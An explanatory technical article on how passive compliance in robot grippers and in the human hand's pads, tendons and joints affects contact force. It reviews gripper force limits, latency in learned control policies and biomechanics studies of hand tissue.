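# Passive compliance in the human hand and in robot grippers as a limit on contact force

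## Passive force limits and why learned controllers need them

A gripper is the device at the end of a robot arm that grasps objects, usually with two or more stiff fingers that a motor drives together. It presses on whatever lies between the fingers, which near people will sometimes be a hand. A passive force limit is an upper bound on this force set by the mechanical parts, such as a clutch that slips, and it holds whatever the controller commands. The human hand has a related feature: its soft pads, yielding joints and tendon-linked fingers soften a contact before any nerve signal can act. Passive limits have become more important as robots controlled by trained neural networks leave the laboratory. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that makers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, while standards bodies are still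 writing the international safety standards for them.

COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021), a test protocol from a European Union project on robot safety, describes a typical accident. A robot is picking up and placing parts next to an operator. The operator reaches into the closing gripper to straighten a part, and the gripper clamps the hand between the part and one jaw.

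*Is the Robotiq Gripper Collaborative?* (Bélanger-Barrette, 2018), a post on Robotiq's own blog, explains that the company's two-finger gripper stops at a set force, not at a set position. If a finger is in the way, the gripper keeps closing until it reaches that force, which users of one version can set from 20 to 235 newtons (N). Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-liter bottle of water. If the power fails, the gripper stays closed until someone restores power and reinitializes it, so cutting the power does not free a trapped hand. Staying closed keeps the gripper from dropping a heavy or sharp object during an emergency stop, which *An Overview of Robotic Grippers* (2023) points out can also cause harm.

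A number in that gripper's firmware limits its force. This limit protects the operator as long as someone has chosen the right number and the electronics enforce it.

### Compliance is not yet a limit

Stiffness is the force needed to push something in a given distance, and compliance is the inverse, the distance it yields per unit of force. COVR's protocol gives the back of the hand a stiffness of 75 N per millimeter. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) model an air-filled protective pad for robot arms at 3 N per millimeter, with 16 mm of travel, in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*. Under the same force, the pad yields 25 times as far as the hand.

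The pad yields through passive compliance, which comes from materials and mechanisms and needs no sensing, computation or power. In active compliance, a controller measures motion or force and adjusts the motors so that they yield.

Neither kind of compliance caps the force by itself. A spring of stiffness k deflected by a distance x exerts a force F = kx, so the force keeps rising as long as the motor keeps driving into it. By Svarny and colleagues' figures, the pad reaches the end of its 16 mm of travel at 48 N. Beyond that point it is nearly rigid, and the force rises much faster.

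### Impacts, squeezes and four meanings of "safe force"

Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the robot briefly hits a body part that can then move away. In a quasi-static contact, the robot keeps squeezing a trapped body part. Both terms come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot systems, adopted the specification's methods for both kinds of contact unchanged.

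The terms "transient" and "quasi-static" don't cover every contact cleanly. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines them twice, first by whether the body part can recoil and later by recoil and duration together. A robot that pins a hand against a table and backs off within a fraction of a second fits neither of the later definitions. Grippers often produce such cases, because a hand between the jaws cannot recoil from the first touch onward, yet the force can still peak early as the moving jaws come to rest. COVR's protocol counts the first 500 milliseconds (ms) of the force signal as the transient phase and everything later as the quasi-static phase, and it calls for the highest force and pressure in each.

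A claim that a gripper's force is "safe" could refer to any of four quantities. Peak impact force is the highest force in the first moments of contact, and it depends on the speed and mass of the moving parts and on how soft the contact is. Local pressure is force divided by contact area, p = F/A. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) cites impact thresholds at the shoulder that were about 38% lower for a wedge than for a cylinder, which matters for any robot that has fingertips or holds a tool. Transferred energy is the share of the robot's kinetic energy that goes into compressing tissue. Zanella and colleagues treat the tissue as a spring of stiffness k and calculate this energy as F²/(2k), so doubling the peak force on the same tissue quadruples the energy. Sustained squeezing force is the force that remains once everything has stopped moving, and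 it depends on the motor and its transmission, no longer on speed and mass.

A part that lowers pressure or impact energy may barely change the squeezing force. A wider jaw spreads the same total force over a larger area. A lighter finger carries less energy into an impact, but the motor can still squeeze just as hard through it.

Svarny and colleagues drove three robot arms into a force-measuring device 2,250 times, with and without the air-filled pads, and with the device either free to slide on bearings or fixed in place. When the device could slide, the pad alone cut the peak force by about 40% on one arm (a UR10e) and about 46% on another (a KUKA iiwa). With the device fixed, the pad cut the peak force by only 6 or 7% on the UR10e at its least restrictive safety setting, and by 26 to 32% on the iiwa. On the iiwa, the clamping force that followed exceeded the specification's limit even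 with the pad on.

These tests differ from gripper contact because the arms struck with their last joint. Both arms also have built-in collision detection, and Svarny and colleagues could not separate its effect from the pad's in the fixed tests. On the UR10e, the pad probably delayed detection by absorbing the start of the collision. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the mechanics, since a pad can spread a short blow over more time but does little to limit the force from a motor that keeps pushing.

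### From the policy to the finger

A learned policy is a neural network trained to turn camera images and other sensor data into robot motion commands. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which also take an instruction in words. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey that compares robot control with the nervous system, traces what happens to a command on its way to the motors. In nearly all the work it covers, the policy outputs a position 5 to 50 times a second, either as a set of joint angles or as the gripper's position and orientation. The policy does not output a force or any information about how the position command will produce one.

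The servo does that job. It is a stack of feedback loops beneath the policy, and the loop at each joint, running at up to 1,000 Hz, computes roughly

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) + Kd × (target speed − actual speed)

where Kp and Kd are fixed gains. A still faster loop drives the current that makes the motor deliver this torque. While the arm moves through free air the error is small, and so is the torque. When something blocks the joint, the torque grows with the error "until something yields or a limit trips", in Zhang and Deng's words. The formula contains no term for what the obstacle is. A tight lid and a person's finger look the same to it.

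As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose the jaws close at 50 mm per second and the servo acts like a spring of 10 N per millimeter at the fingertip. If a finger stops the jaw while its target position keeps moving at that speed, the force rises by 500 N per second, ignoring the speed term and the give in the finger. The force reaches 50 N after 100 ms and 150 N after 300 ms.

A large model can take tens to hundreds of milliseconds just to compute a response. Zhang and Deng put one inference, the pass from sensor data to commands, at 50 to 300 ms. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives an example in which the controller needs a new target every 20 ms, but π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, takes 76 ms to generate its output on a fast consumer graphics card. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 ms on the same card. *Real-Time Execution of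 Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites 321 ms for a model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had already optimized for speed.

Robot builders use action chunks to keep the robot moving while the policy computes. From one observation, the policy predicts a series of targets, usually covering 0.5 to 2 seconds, and the robot follows them while the policy computes the next series. Fewer decisions per task also leave fewer chances for errors to compound. However, new observations cannot change a chunk while it runs. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes this as open-loop operation between observations. If a finger enters the gap between the jaws just after the camera frame used for the current chunk, the policy has computed all the remaining targets as if the gap were empty. Only the servo responds to the finger, and it keeps driving the jaws toward those targets. In the example above,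 another half second of closing would bring the force to 250 N, unless the motor reached its torque limit or the jaws reached the end of their travel first.

Starting the next inference while the old chunk is still running removes the pauses between chunks but not the delay, because the image behind the new chunk is already old when the chunk arrives. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time policies has concentrated on smooth joins between chunks and has often overlooked reaction time. The joins also affect contact force. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes jitter and sudden jumps when a robot switches to each new chunk as it arrives. Once the gripper is touching something, a jump in its target position causes a jump in force. At a stiffness of 10 N per millimeter, a 3 mm jump adds 30 N.

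Some newer systems have much higher nominal control rates. Pei describes Helix 02, from the humanoid maker Figure, in which one network sends joint targets for the whole body, including the fingers, at 200 Hz, and a small learned controller beneath it runs at 1,000 Hz. Pei also warns that a 1,000 Hz controller can still react slowly if perception and communication account for most of the delay. Meanwhile, the force on a fingertip can rise within a few milliseconds of touch.

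### Three places to add yielding

Zhang and Deng distinguish three places beneath the policy where a designer can put a spring. One is the hardware. A remote-center-compliance wrist holds the gripper on elastic elements arranged so that when a peg touches the sloped rim of a hole, the contact forces push it into alignment. A series elastic actuator has a spring between the motor and the load. The spring's deflection is proportional to the force, so the motor can set a force by setting a position. These springs yield without the delay of sensing or computation, but the designer fixes their stiffness once, so a wrist soft enough for a hand may be too soft for the task.

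Impedance control uses torque commands to make an arm behave like a spring. The controller measures how far the arm is from its target and how fast it is moving, calculates the force that an imaginary spring and damper would exert, and has the motors produce it. An ordinary position servo does nearly the same thing, but impedance control lets software lower the stiffness for a delicate task or change it halfway through a movement. Few policies use this ability; in the force-aware ones that *Imp-ACT* (2026) reviews, touch alters only the predicted motion, and the low-level controller still sets the compliance. For the motors to deliver the commanded torque, the arm needs a backdrivable transmission (one that an outside push can turn), a series spring, or a torque sensor in each joint, as on the KUKA iiwa. Conventional industrial arms have none of these, and their gearbox friction and the motor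 inertia, amplified by a high gear ratio, make motor current a poor measure of external force.

Admittance control suits those stiff arms because it simulates a spring by shifting the position target. A force sensor at the wrist measures the contact force, and the controller computes how far the simulated spring would move under that force and shifts the target by that distance. The arm then yields even though its servo remains stiff. However, it can yield only to forces the sensor registers, which is a problem in the opening case. If the hand is caught between one jaw and a part resting against the other, the two jaws push with equal force in opposite directions. These forces cancel before they reach the wrist, so the sensor reads almost nothing while the gripper crushes the hand.

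### Which bounds hold for every command?

All three methods make the force predictable when the target is sensible. But a virtual spring pushes ten times as hard toward a target 10 cm beyond the finger as toward one 1 cm beyond it, up to the motors' limit. A steel spring does the same until it bottoms out, if the motor behind it is strong enough. The force the gripper can exert therefore still depends on the targets the higher-level controller sends.

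When a person has written a robot's program, someone can list its targets and test them. COVR's protocol assumes this is possible and calls for a separate measurement for every combination of starting position, closing speed, clamping force and workpiece that applies to the hazard. A network that chooses its targets from camera images has no such list, and good behavior in trials is only a partial substitute. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, told Robotics & Automation News that being clever on average is different from being safe in the worst case. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, sort the evidence for safe robot manipulation into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results, and they find the formal support weak for long tasks with a lot of contact. Pei adds that a short trial without incidents does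 not establish an incident rate of zero. Pei also found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of multi-fingered hands.

One response is to filter the commands in software. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) describes a filter that every proposed compliance setting must pass before the robot executes it, whether the setting comes from a network, a classical controller or a random generator. This usefully limits commands, but it depends on working sensors, correct code and electrical power. A slipping clutch between the motor and finger needs none of these, but it limits only the torque that passes through it, not the finger's momentum. Evaluating any pad, spring, clutch, controller or filter therefore means determining which of the four quantities it bounds and whether that bound holds for every command the policy could send.

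## How the heel of the hand and the fingertips soften contact

The soft tissue of the palm and fingertips greatly lowers local pressure and somewhat lowers the peak force of an impact, but it does not limit the force of a squeeze. It works in three ways. The tissue stiffens as it compresses. It resists fast compression more than slow compression and turns much of the energy into heat. It also flattens, so the contact area grows with the force.

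### Skin, fat and muscle

The skin of the palm is thick, hairless and fairly rigid. In *Wound Healing and Therapy in Soft Tissue Defects*, a review for surgeons, Demmer, Sorg and colleagues (2021) describe how the creases of the palm anchor the skin to the tough sheet of connective tissue underneath. Walls of connective tissue perpendicular to the surface divide the fat between the skin and that sheet into compartments. Fat hardly changes volume under pressure, so when something presses on a compartment from above, the fat pushes against the walls and loads the neighboring compartments. According to Demmer and colleagues, this arrangement spreads pressure from a point over a large area. The skin on the back of the hand is thin and loose, with little fat to cushion it, so it can shift over the tendons as the fingers bend.

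The fingertip pad, or pulp, has a similar structure. Strong fibrous walls run from the skin through the fat to the surface of the last finger bone (Gehring, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *A Novel Surgical Technique for Resuspension of Digital Pulp Tissue*). If an injury tears these walls, the pad slides over the bone and the finger no longer grips properly.

The heel of the hand also has two groups of muscles, which form the mounds at the base of the thumb and the base of the little finger. *Imaging of the intrinsic muscles of the hand* (2026) describes a thin sheet of muscle on the little-finger side, which lies in the tissue just under the skin and attaches to the skin. The same side has a distinct pad of fat. According to *Surgical Anatomy of the Supraretinacular Fat Pad* (2024), this pad may protect a nerve and blood vessels when a rounded object presses hard into the palm.

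The hand's soft tissue is thin in places. Over the trapezium, a small wrist bone at the base of the thumb, it is about 2.5 to 3 mm thick, so an object can sink in only a little before it meets bone.

### Stiffening under load

Spartacus, Shojaeizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *In vivo soft tissue compressive properties of the human hand*, measured how this thin layer compresses in 15 healthy adults aged 21 to 29. A motor pushed a flat-ended rod, 3 mm across, into the skin over the trapezium, where earlier work had found the highest forces when people fall on their hands. The rod moved in and out 22 times at 0.2 Hz, with a target depth of half the tissue's thickness. They then repeated the test at 20 Hz and at other wrist angles.

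At the slow rate with the wrist straight, the average stiffness roughly doubled, from 0.26 N per millimeter over the first 5% of the tissue's thickness to 0.54 N per millimeter between 25 and 30%. Soft tissue generally stiffens like this because its collagen fibers start out slack and then pull taut. Here, the layer of tissue between the rod and the bone was also getting thinner.

The tip of the rod covers about 7 square millimeters, and Spartacus and colleagues caution that it measures only local properties, so these figures do not give the stiffness of a whole palm. In standard contact mechanics, the stiffness under a flat punch grows with the punch's diameter if the soft material is deep, and with its area or faster if the material is a thin layer over something hard. By that reasoning, a flat jaw face 30 mm across would meet at least ten times the stiffness the rod did, and possibly a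 hundred times or more. The 75 N per millimeter that COVR's protocol assigns to the back of the hand is about 140 times the palm's 0.54 N per millimeter. The back of the hand has less padding, but much of that gap may come from the difference in contact size.

In *Non-linear viscoelastic models predict fingertip pulp force-displacement characteristics during voluntary tapping*, Jindrich, Zhou and colleagues (2003) measured the whole fingertip pad in use. Eight adults tapped a rigid force sensor with the index finger once a second while a camera tracked a small light glued to the fingernail. Because the nail moves with the bone, its travel after first contact shows how far the pulp has compressed. The subjects tapped at normal and at high speed, with the hand relaxed and with the other fingers squeezed against the palm. Depending on the condition, the fingertip hit the sensor at an average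 of 0.66 to 0.91 meters per second, the force peaked at an average of 1.9 to 3.3 N after about 4 ms, and the pulp compressed by an average of 1.7 to 2.1 mm.

Jindrich and colleagues describe the elastic part of this response with an exponential law:

F = (b/m)(e^(mx) − 1)

Here x is the compression, b is the stiffness at first touch, and m sets how fast the stiffness rises. For relaxed taps at normal speed, b averaged 0.25 N per millimeter and m averaged 2.48 per millimeter. Once the pulp has begun to compress, each added millimeter therefore multiplies the force by about e^2.5, or twelve. The formula gives 1.1 N at 1 mm and 14 N at 2 mm.

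The averaged parameters show the shape of the curve but don't reproduce an average tap. At 1.67 mm, the average compression for maximum force, the formula gives 6.2 N, while the measured maximum averaged only 2.35 N. The model also includes a relaxation term, but it lowers the force by less than a fifth. Most of the gap probably comes from the averaging, because people with stiffer pulp compress it less, and combining an average m with an average compression ignores that relationship. With parameters fitted to each tap, the model reproduced the measured forces with errors of about 10%. Across the eight subjects, m ranged from 1.8 to 3.4, so an extra millimeter of compression multiplies the force by 6 in one person and by 30 in another.

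The exponential shape also changes how peak force depends on the energy of an impact. Integrating the formula gives the work done in compressing the pulp as (F − bx)/m. At a few newtons the term bx is fairly small, so the energy is nearly proportional to the force, and doubling the energy nearly doubles the peak force. In a linear spring the energy is F²/(2k), so doubling it raises the peak force by only 41%. The tapping data fit the exponential formula better. Between relaxed taps at normal and at high speed, the energy going into the pulp rose by 43% and the peak force by 40%, compared with the rise of about 20% expected from a linear spring. A fingertip therefore cushions light contacts well, but becomes less effective as contacts get harder.

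### Speed and energy loss

Tissue also resists more when compressed quickly. In Spartacus and colleagues' tests, the peak force was 2 to 2.75 times as high at 20 Hz as at 0.2 Hz. The machine could not compress the tissue by half its thickness at 20 Hz, so they compared the two rates at 31%. The average stiffnesses for all 15 people, in newtons per millimeter, were as follows.

| Wrist bent back by | 0.2 Hz, first 5% of thickness | 0.2 Hz, 25–30% | 20 Hz, first 5% | 20 Hz, 25–30% |
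| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| 45° | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 1.25 |
| 65° | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.04 |

The test frequencies can be roughly converted to speeds for comparison with a closing gripper. If the tissue was 2.75 mm thick and the rod moved sinusoidally through 31% of that, its top speed was around 50 mm per second at 20 Hz and well under 1 mm per second at 0.2 Hz. Spartacus and colleagues recommend the slow results for simulations of grasping, including robotic grasping. That makes sense for a hand that already holds an object, but a jaw that runs into someone's palm at 50 mm per second, the speed in the earlier example, is much closer to the fast test.

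Stiffness also varied widely between people. At the slow rate with the wrist straight, it ranged from 0.11 to 1.78 N per millimeter at the larger depth, and the people with the softest tissue in one test were not always the softest in the next. Neither sex nor wrist angle had a consistent effect. All the participants were under 30, which leaves out much of the workforce. Abdouni, Djaghloul and colleagues (2017), in *Biophysical properties of the human finger for touch comprehension*, tested the fingers of 40 people from their twenties to around 60 and found that the tissue stiffened with age and was generally stiffer in women. Spartacus and colleagues advise modelers to use the range of measured values instead of the average alone. That seems right for safety work too, since a gripper may close on a hand anywhere in that range.

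When the rod withdrew, the tissue pushed back with less force than it had taken to compress it. This difference, called hysteresis, reflects energy that the tissue turned into heat. In the tapping tests, the pulp dissipated an average of 81% of the energy that went into it. A ball with the same loss would bounce back to about a fifth of the height it fell from. The share barely changed between conditions, although the average energy going in varied by more than half. Jindrich and colleagues put the kinetic energy of the moving finger at about 3 millijoules, of which the pulp absorbed about 60%. The rest went into the hand and arm, whose joints and tendons also yield.

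Energy loss in the tissue mainly reduces the rebound, which comes after the peak force, so high energy loss does not imply a low peak. The viscous resistance that dissipates the energy also makes the tissue stiffer when it is compressed quickly.

If the compression is held constant, the force in Jindrich and colleagues' model falls by about 18%, mostly within the first 10 ms, and then stays level for the rest of a hold of up to about a second. This would bring a trapped hand very little relief. A gripper that closes to a set force would cancel even that, because its motor would push further into the tissue to restore the force.

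Taps made with the other fingers clenched combined an impact and a sustained push in the same contact. At normal speed, the impact peak averaged 1.90 N, about 4 ms after contact, but the highest force of the whole tap averaged 2.86 N and came at about 32 ms. Jindrich and colleagues suggest that tensing the other fingers may have affected the muscles that bend the index finger. The pulp softened the impact, but it could not stop those muscles from pressing harder afterward.

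### Growth of the contact area

A soft pad flattens as it presses on a surface, so more skin shares the load. Hiramatsu, Kimura and colleagues (2015), in *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, measured this in 17 young adults, who pressed a finger against a clear, lit plate while a camera recorded the patch of skin in contact. For the index finger, between 0.01 and 4 N, the area in square millimeters followed

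A = 122.9 × F^0.41

with F in newtons. The thumb's contact patch was larger but grew in nearly the same way, with an exponent of 0.44. *Dynamics of fingertip contact during the onset of tangential slip* (2014) also reports an exponent of around 0.4.

Contact area grows with force F as F^0.41, so mean pressure grows as F^0.59, and quadrupling the force raises the pressure only about 2.3 times. At 1 N, the index finger touches the plate over 123 square millimeters, at a mean pressure of about 8 kilopascals (kPa). At 4 N, the area is about 217 square millimeters and the mean pressure about 18 kPa. With a hard fingertip whose contact area stayed fixed, the pressure would have quadrupled to about 33 kPa.

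Hiramatsu and colleagues also measured how far the pad indents. The indentation grew as F^0.40, so force grows as roughly the 2.5th power of indentation, and pressing twice as deep takes between five and six times the force. This formula differs from the exponential law for taps but shows the same steep stiffening. The results of the two studies are also roughly consistent on the effect of speed. At 3.25 N, the gripping formula gives an indentation of about 2.5 mm, while the fast relaxed taps reached that force at 1.9 mm.

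The area cannot keep growing at this rate, because a fingertip has limited skin to bring into contact. In *Biomechanics of the finger pad in response to torsion*, du Bois de Dunilac, Córdova Bulens and colleagues (2023) pressed a glass plate against the index fingers of seven adults with forces from 0.5 to 10 N, and the contact area also increased with force. But Hiramatsu and colleagues fitted their formula only up to 4 N, so it may overestimate the area and underestimate the pressure at higher forces.

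The forces used in light handling are within the formula's range. Hiramatsu and colleagues' subjects held a 200-gram object with an average force of 1.4 N when its sides were sandpaper and 2.7 N when they were slippery rayon. The Robotiq gripper's lowest force setting, 20 N, is twice the highest force in the glass-plate tests. If the contact area has nearly stopped growing at 20 N, further increases in force raise the pressure almost in proportion.

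### What padding does in a fall

Falls load the heel of the hand far more heavily than handling does. In *Pressure distribution over the palm region during forward falls*, Choi and Robinovitch (2011) tested how a 5 mm foam pad on the palm changes this load. They simulated falls with 13 young women, seven with a high body mass index (BMI) and six with a low one. In each trial, they released the woman's torso so that she landed on both outstretched hands, with her arms at 20° or 40° from the vertical. Each woman did this with and without the pad. The researchers measured the peak pressure, the total force, and the force within 2.5 cm of the scaphoid, a wrist bone near the base of the thumb, and called this circle the danger zone.

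The foam cut peak pressure on the palm by 83% but cut peak force on the danger zone around the scaphoid by only 13%. The total force may have fallen by even less, since some of the force may have moved to other parts of the palm. Choi and Robinovitch conclude that even this thin layer protects against wrist injury by lowering peak pressure. That conclusion is reasonable if high local pressure causes the injury, but much weaker if the total load on the wrist does.

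The hand's own padding also redistributed load, so in women with thicker palm tissue, the pressure peak lay farther from the scaphoid and more force fell outside the danger zone. BMI did not correlate significantly with tissue thickness, and peak pressure was 77% higher in the high-BMI group.

Padding can reduce the total force of an impact if it is soft enough. Hwang and Kim (2004), in *Shock-Absorbing Effects of Various Padding Conditions in Improving Efficacy of Wrist Guards*, had 15 adults swing a forearm down so that the hand struck a force plate at about 2 meters per second. They compared a wrist guard without its palm splint, which they treated as a bare hand, with the complete guard and with two padded versions. One version had a 13 mm pad of Sorbothane, a rubbery polymer used to absorb vibration, and the other had an air-filled bag of the same thickness. The Sorbothane did not significantly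 reduce the peak force. The air bag reduced it by 32% and delayed the peak from 10–12 ms after contact to about 19 ms.

With either pad, energy absorption was more than 39% higher than with the bare hand, so it does not explain the difference. Hwang and Kim point to stiffness. Sorbothane is stiffer than the tissue of the hand, and when two springs press against each other, the softer one compresses more. With a stiff pad, most of the compression therefore still occurs in the hand, however well the pad damps vibration. But a pad that is too soft for its thickness reaches its full compression early, so a pad needs to be both soft enough and thick enough.

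Hwang and Kim's test ended within about 20 ms, so it left out the next stage of a real fall, when the arms have to stop the rest of the body. Robinovitch and Chiu (1998), in *Surface stiffness affects impact force during a fall on the outstretched hand*, studied both stages with experiments and a mechanical model. On a hard surface, the force on the hand has a sharp first peak followed by a slower, lower one. A softer floor, within practical limits, lowered the first peak but not the second peak or the force that reached the shoulder. In their model, the first peak depends on how fast the wrist is moving when its damping absorbs the impact, and a soft surface reduces that speed. The second depends on how far the shoulder has to deflect to stop the body, which a thin soft layer hardly changes. Robinovitch and Chiu expect soft floors to prevent some wrist injuries in falls from standing height,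 where the second peak stays below the injury level, but to give little protection in falls from greater heights.

A falling body has a fixed amount of energy to lose, and the force fades once the body stops, but a gripper's motor can keep pushing.

### The force on the other body

All these studies of falls measured protection for the person falling. When two people touch, or a robot touches a person, each body pushes on the other with the same force. A soft layer on either body lowers the peak force of an impact for both, and can also lower the pressure on both by enlarging the contact area, but it does not by itself make a hand gentle.

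The soft padding on the heel of the hand does not limit a strike to low force. *Upper Limb Strikes Reactive Forces in Mix Martial Art Athletes* (2020) reports higher peak forces for palm strikes than for straight punches, in both men and women, and suggests that force may pass to the target more efficiently through the forearm than through the bones of the hand behind the knuckles. In *Performance Level and Strike Type during Ground and Pound Determine Impact Characteristics* (2022), the palm strike had the highest peak force of the three strikes tested, ahead of the punch and the elbow. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the padding, because the technique and the amount of body weight behind the blow also differ.

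When a bare metal jaw closes on a hand, almost all the deformation occurs in the hand's tissue. The measurements of palm and fingertip stiffness then describe how that tissue deforms as it approaches injury. A pad on the jaw can take up much of that deformation only if it is softer than the part of the hand it meets, over the whole contact and at the speed of closing.

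## How tendons, ligaments and joints let the fingers yield

The pad of a fingertip compresses by about 2 mm in a light tap, and by then it is stiff. The joints behind it can yield much further. In a relaxed index finger, most of the resistance at the knuckle comes from the ligaments and the joint capsule, the sleeve of tissue around the joint. Tensing the muscles can make the finger several times stiffer. None of these tissues limits how hard a person can squeeze.

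### Tendons that cross several joints

A finger has three joints: the knuckle, the middle joint and the end joint. The main muscles that bend them are in the forearm and pull through long tendons. *Finger joint motion generated by individual extrinsic muscles* (Nimbarte, Kaz and Li, 2008) describes the routes of these tendons. The deep flexor tendon runs along the palm side past all three joints to the last bone. The superficial flexor tendon attaches one bone earlier, so it crosses only the knuckle and the middle joint. On the back of the finger, the extensor tendon passes over the knuckle and splits into three slips at the middle joint. The central slip attaches to the middle bone, and the two side slips continue to the last bone.

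Small muscles inside the hand also pull on these slips. Hu, Howard and Ren (2014), in *Biomechanical Analysis of the Human Finger Extensor Mechanism during Isometric Pressing*, describe the arrangement as a network of tendon through which a small muscle that bends the knuckle can also straighten the two joints beyond it. They had six men press a force plate as hard as they could with the index finger, then calculated the muscle forces with and without the network. Including it lowered the calculated forces in the small muscles by 22 to 61%, though this is a difference between two models, not a measurement. In the model with the network, the flexor had to pull with five to nine newtons for every newton at the fingertip, because the tendons run close to the joints and have little leverage.

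Nimbarte and colleagues fixed ten cadaver hands in place, pulled the long tendons of the index finger one at a time, and tracked the bones with cameras. A pull of 13.2 N on the deep flexor bent the knuckle by an average of 20°, the middle joint by 42° and the end joint by 29°. A pull of 9.8 N on the superficial flexor bent the knuckle by 25° and the middle joint by 48°, but did not move the end joint. Each of the finger's two extensor tendons straightened the knuckle and middle joint by 13 to 18°, but the end joint by only about 4°.

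When the pull on a flexor reached 3% of the muscle's estimated strength, the middle joint had completed about 80% of its movement and the knuckle only about half. Nimbarte and colleagues suggest that the knuckle resists more at first because more muscles cross it.

This resistance also helps the finger close. Kamper and Rymer (2001), in *A biomechanical simulation of the effect of the extrinsic flexor muscles*, modeled the index finger as a chain of rigid links, with ropes and pulleys for the flexor tendons. Without joint stiffness and damping, shortening the ropes straightened the knuckle slightly. With values measured on real fingers, all three joints bent together, probably because a stiff middle joint resists bending and so passes some of the closing motion back to the first bone.

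The linkage also affects how a finger yields to a push. Suppose a muscle holds its tendon at a fixed length. Contact can still straighten one joint if another bends enough to compensate. For small movements,

r₁Δθ₁ + r₂Δθ₂ + r₃Δθ₃ = 0

where r is the tendon's lever arm at each joint and Δθ is the angle by which that joint bends. The tendon fixes only this sum, so the finger can change shape around an object without stretching the tendon at all. How much force this takes depends on the stiffness of the joints and on the other muscles.

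Neighboring fingers also move each other. Bands of tissue connect the extensor tendons on the back of the hand just before the knuckles, and webs of skin join the fingers at the base. The review *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers strapped one finger at a time to a small paddle and rotated its knuckle. The other fingers moved almost as much as when the subjects made the same movement themselves. *How the hand has shaped sign languages* cites a post-mortem study in which pulling the extensor tendon of any one finger extended all of them, the nearest ones most. An object that pushes one finger aside therefore also has to move other parts of the hand.

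### Soft tendons or soft joints?

The tendons that flex the fingers stretch little under load, although stretchy tendons are a common explanation for the give in a finger. For *High Stiffness of Human Digital Flexor Tendons* (2006), Ward, Loren and colleagues removed the finger flexors from five cadaver arms, estimated each muscle's maximum force from its cross-section, and loaded each tendon to that force in a warm salt bath. The tendons lengthened by an average of 1.2%, compared with 1.8 to 3.7% for wrist tendons in earlier tests. Ward and colleagues conclude that such stiff tendons suit precise control of fingertip position.

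At full load, the superficial flexor tendon of the index finger stretches by about 1.9 mm. Using ultrasound, van Beek, Gijsbertse and colleagues (2018) found in *Tendon displacements during voluntary and involuntary finger movements* that the same tendon travels about 27 mm when a person curls the finger into the palm. By these figures, the stretch at full load is only about 7% of the tendon's normal travel.

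However, another of van Beek and colleagues' results suggests that the tendons stretch more. Their nine subjects bent one finger while wooden blocks held the neighboring fingers straight. The joints of the held fingers moved by about 5° or less, but their tendons still shifted by about 9 mm near the wrist, which van Beek and colleagues interpret as stretch. In a tendon 250 mm long, that would be a stretch of 3.6%, three times the average that Ward and colleagues measured at full load.

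Ward and colleagues may have loaded the tendons too lightly, since they put the maximum force of the index finger's deep flexor at 39 N, while Nimbarte and colleagues used 132 N for the same muscle. But this would explain little of the gap, because the held fingers were probably pulling well below their maximum. Some of the 9 mm may have been slack coming out of the tendon, or movement of the surrounding tissue. The tendons are probably stiff, but the ultrasound result leaves some doubt about how stiff they are in a living hand.

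In a relaxed finger, the exact figure matters less, because each tendon is attached to a slack muscle that stretches far more easily. It is more useful to compare the muscle and tendon together with the tissues of the joint itself. Kuo and Deshpande (2012), in *Muscle-tendon units provide limited contributions to the passive stiffness*, did this at the knuckle of the index finger, expecting the muscles and tendons to provide most of the resistance. They recorded the joint angle and fingertip force of ten people, calculated the work needed to move the relaxed joint, and used a model of each person's muscles to estimate how much of that work went into stretching them.

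In all ten people, the muscles and tendons accounted for less than half of the work and the capsule and ligaments for the rest. The capsule and ligaments contributed more throughout the joint's range. Nearly all of the muscles' share came from the long muscles in the forearm. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on the muscle models, but the result contradicted Kuo and Deshpande's hypothesis in every subject.

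The total resistance can be modeled with a double exponential, a curve that is shallow in the middle and steep toward both ends. A relaxed finger moves easily in the middle of its range because its muscles are slack and its ligaments are loose. Near either end, the ligaments tighten and the joint reaches its limit. A finger that is already bent back can therefore yield little further in that direction.

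### Tense fingers are stiffer

When a person uses their muscles, the finger becomes stiffer. Hajian and Howe (1997), in *Identification of the Mechanical Impedance at the Human Finger Tip*, measured this before reflexes could interfere. As Höppner, Lakatos and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Grasp Perturbator*, they used a pneumatic device that moved the index finger by about 5 mm while the subject exerted a steady force, and they kept each push to 20 to 30 ms. They then fitted the motion with the equation

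F = ma + bv + kx

where F is the applied force, a, v and x are the finger's acceleration, speed and displacement, m is its effective mass, b its damping and k its stiffness. In every subject, damping and stiffness rose as the finger pressed harder. Hajian later found that both rise almost linearly with force in a pinch between finger and thumb.

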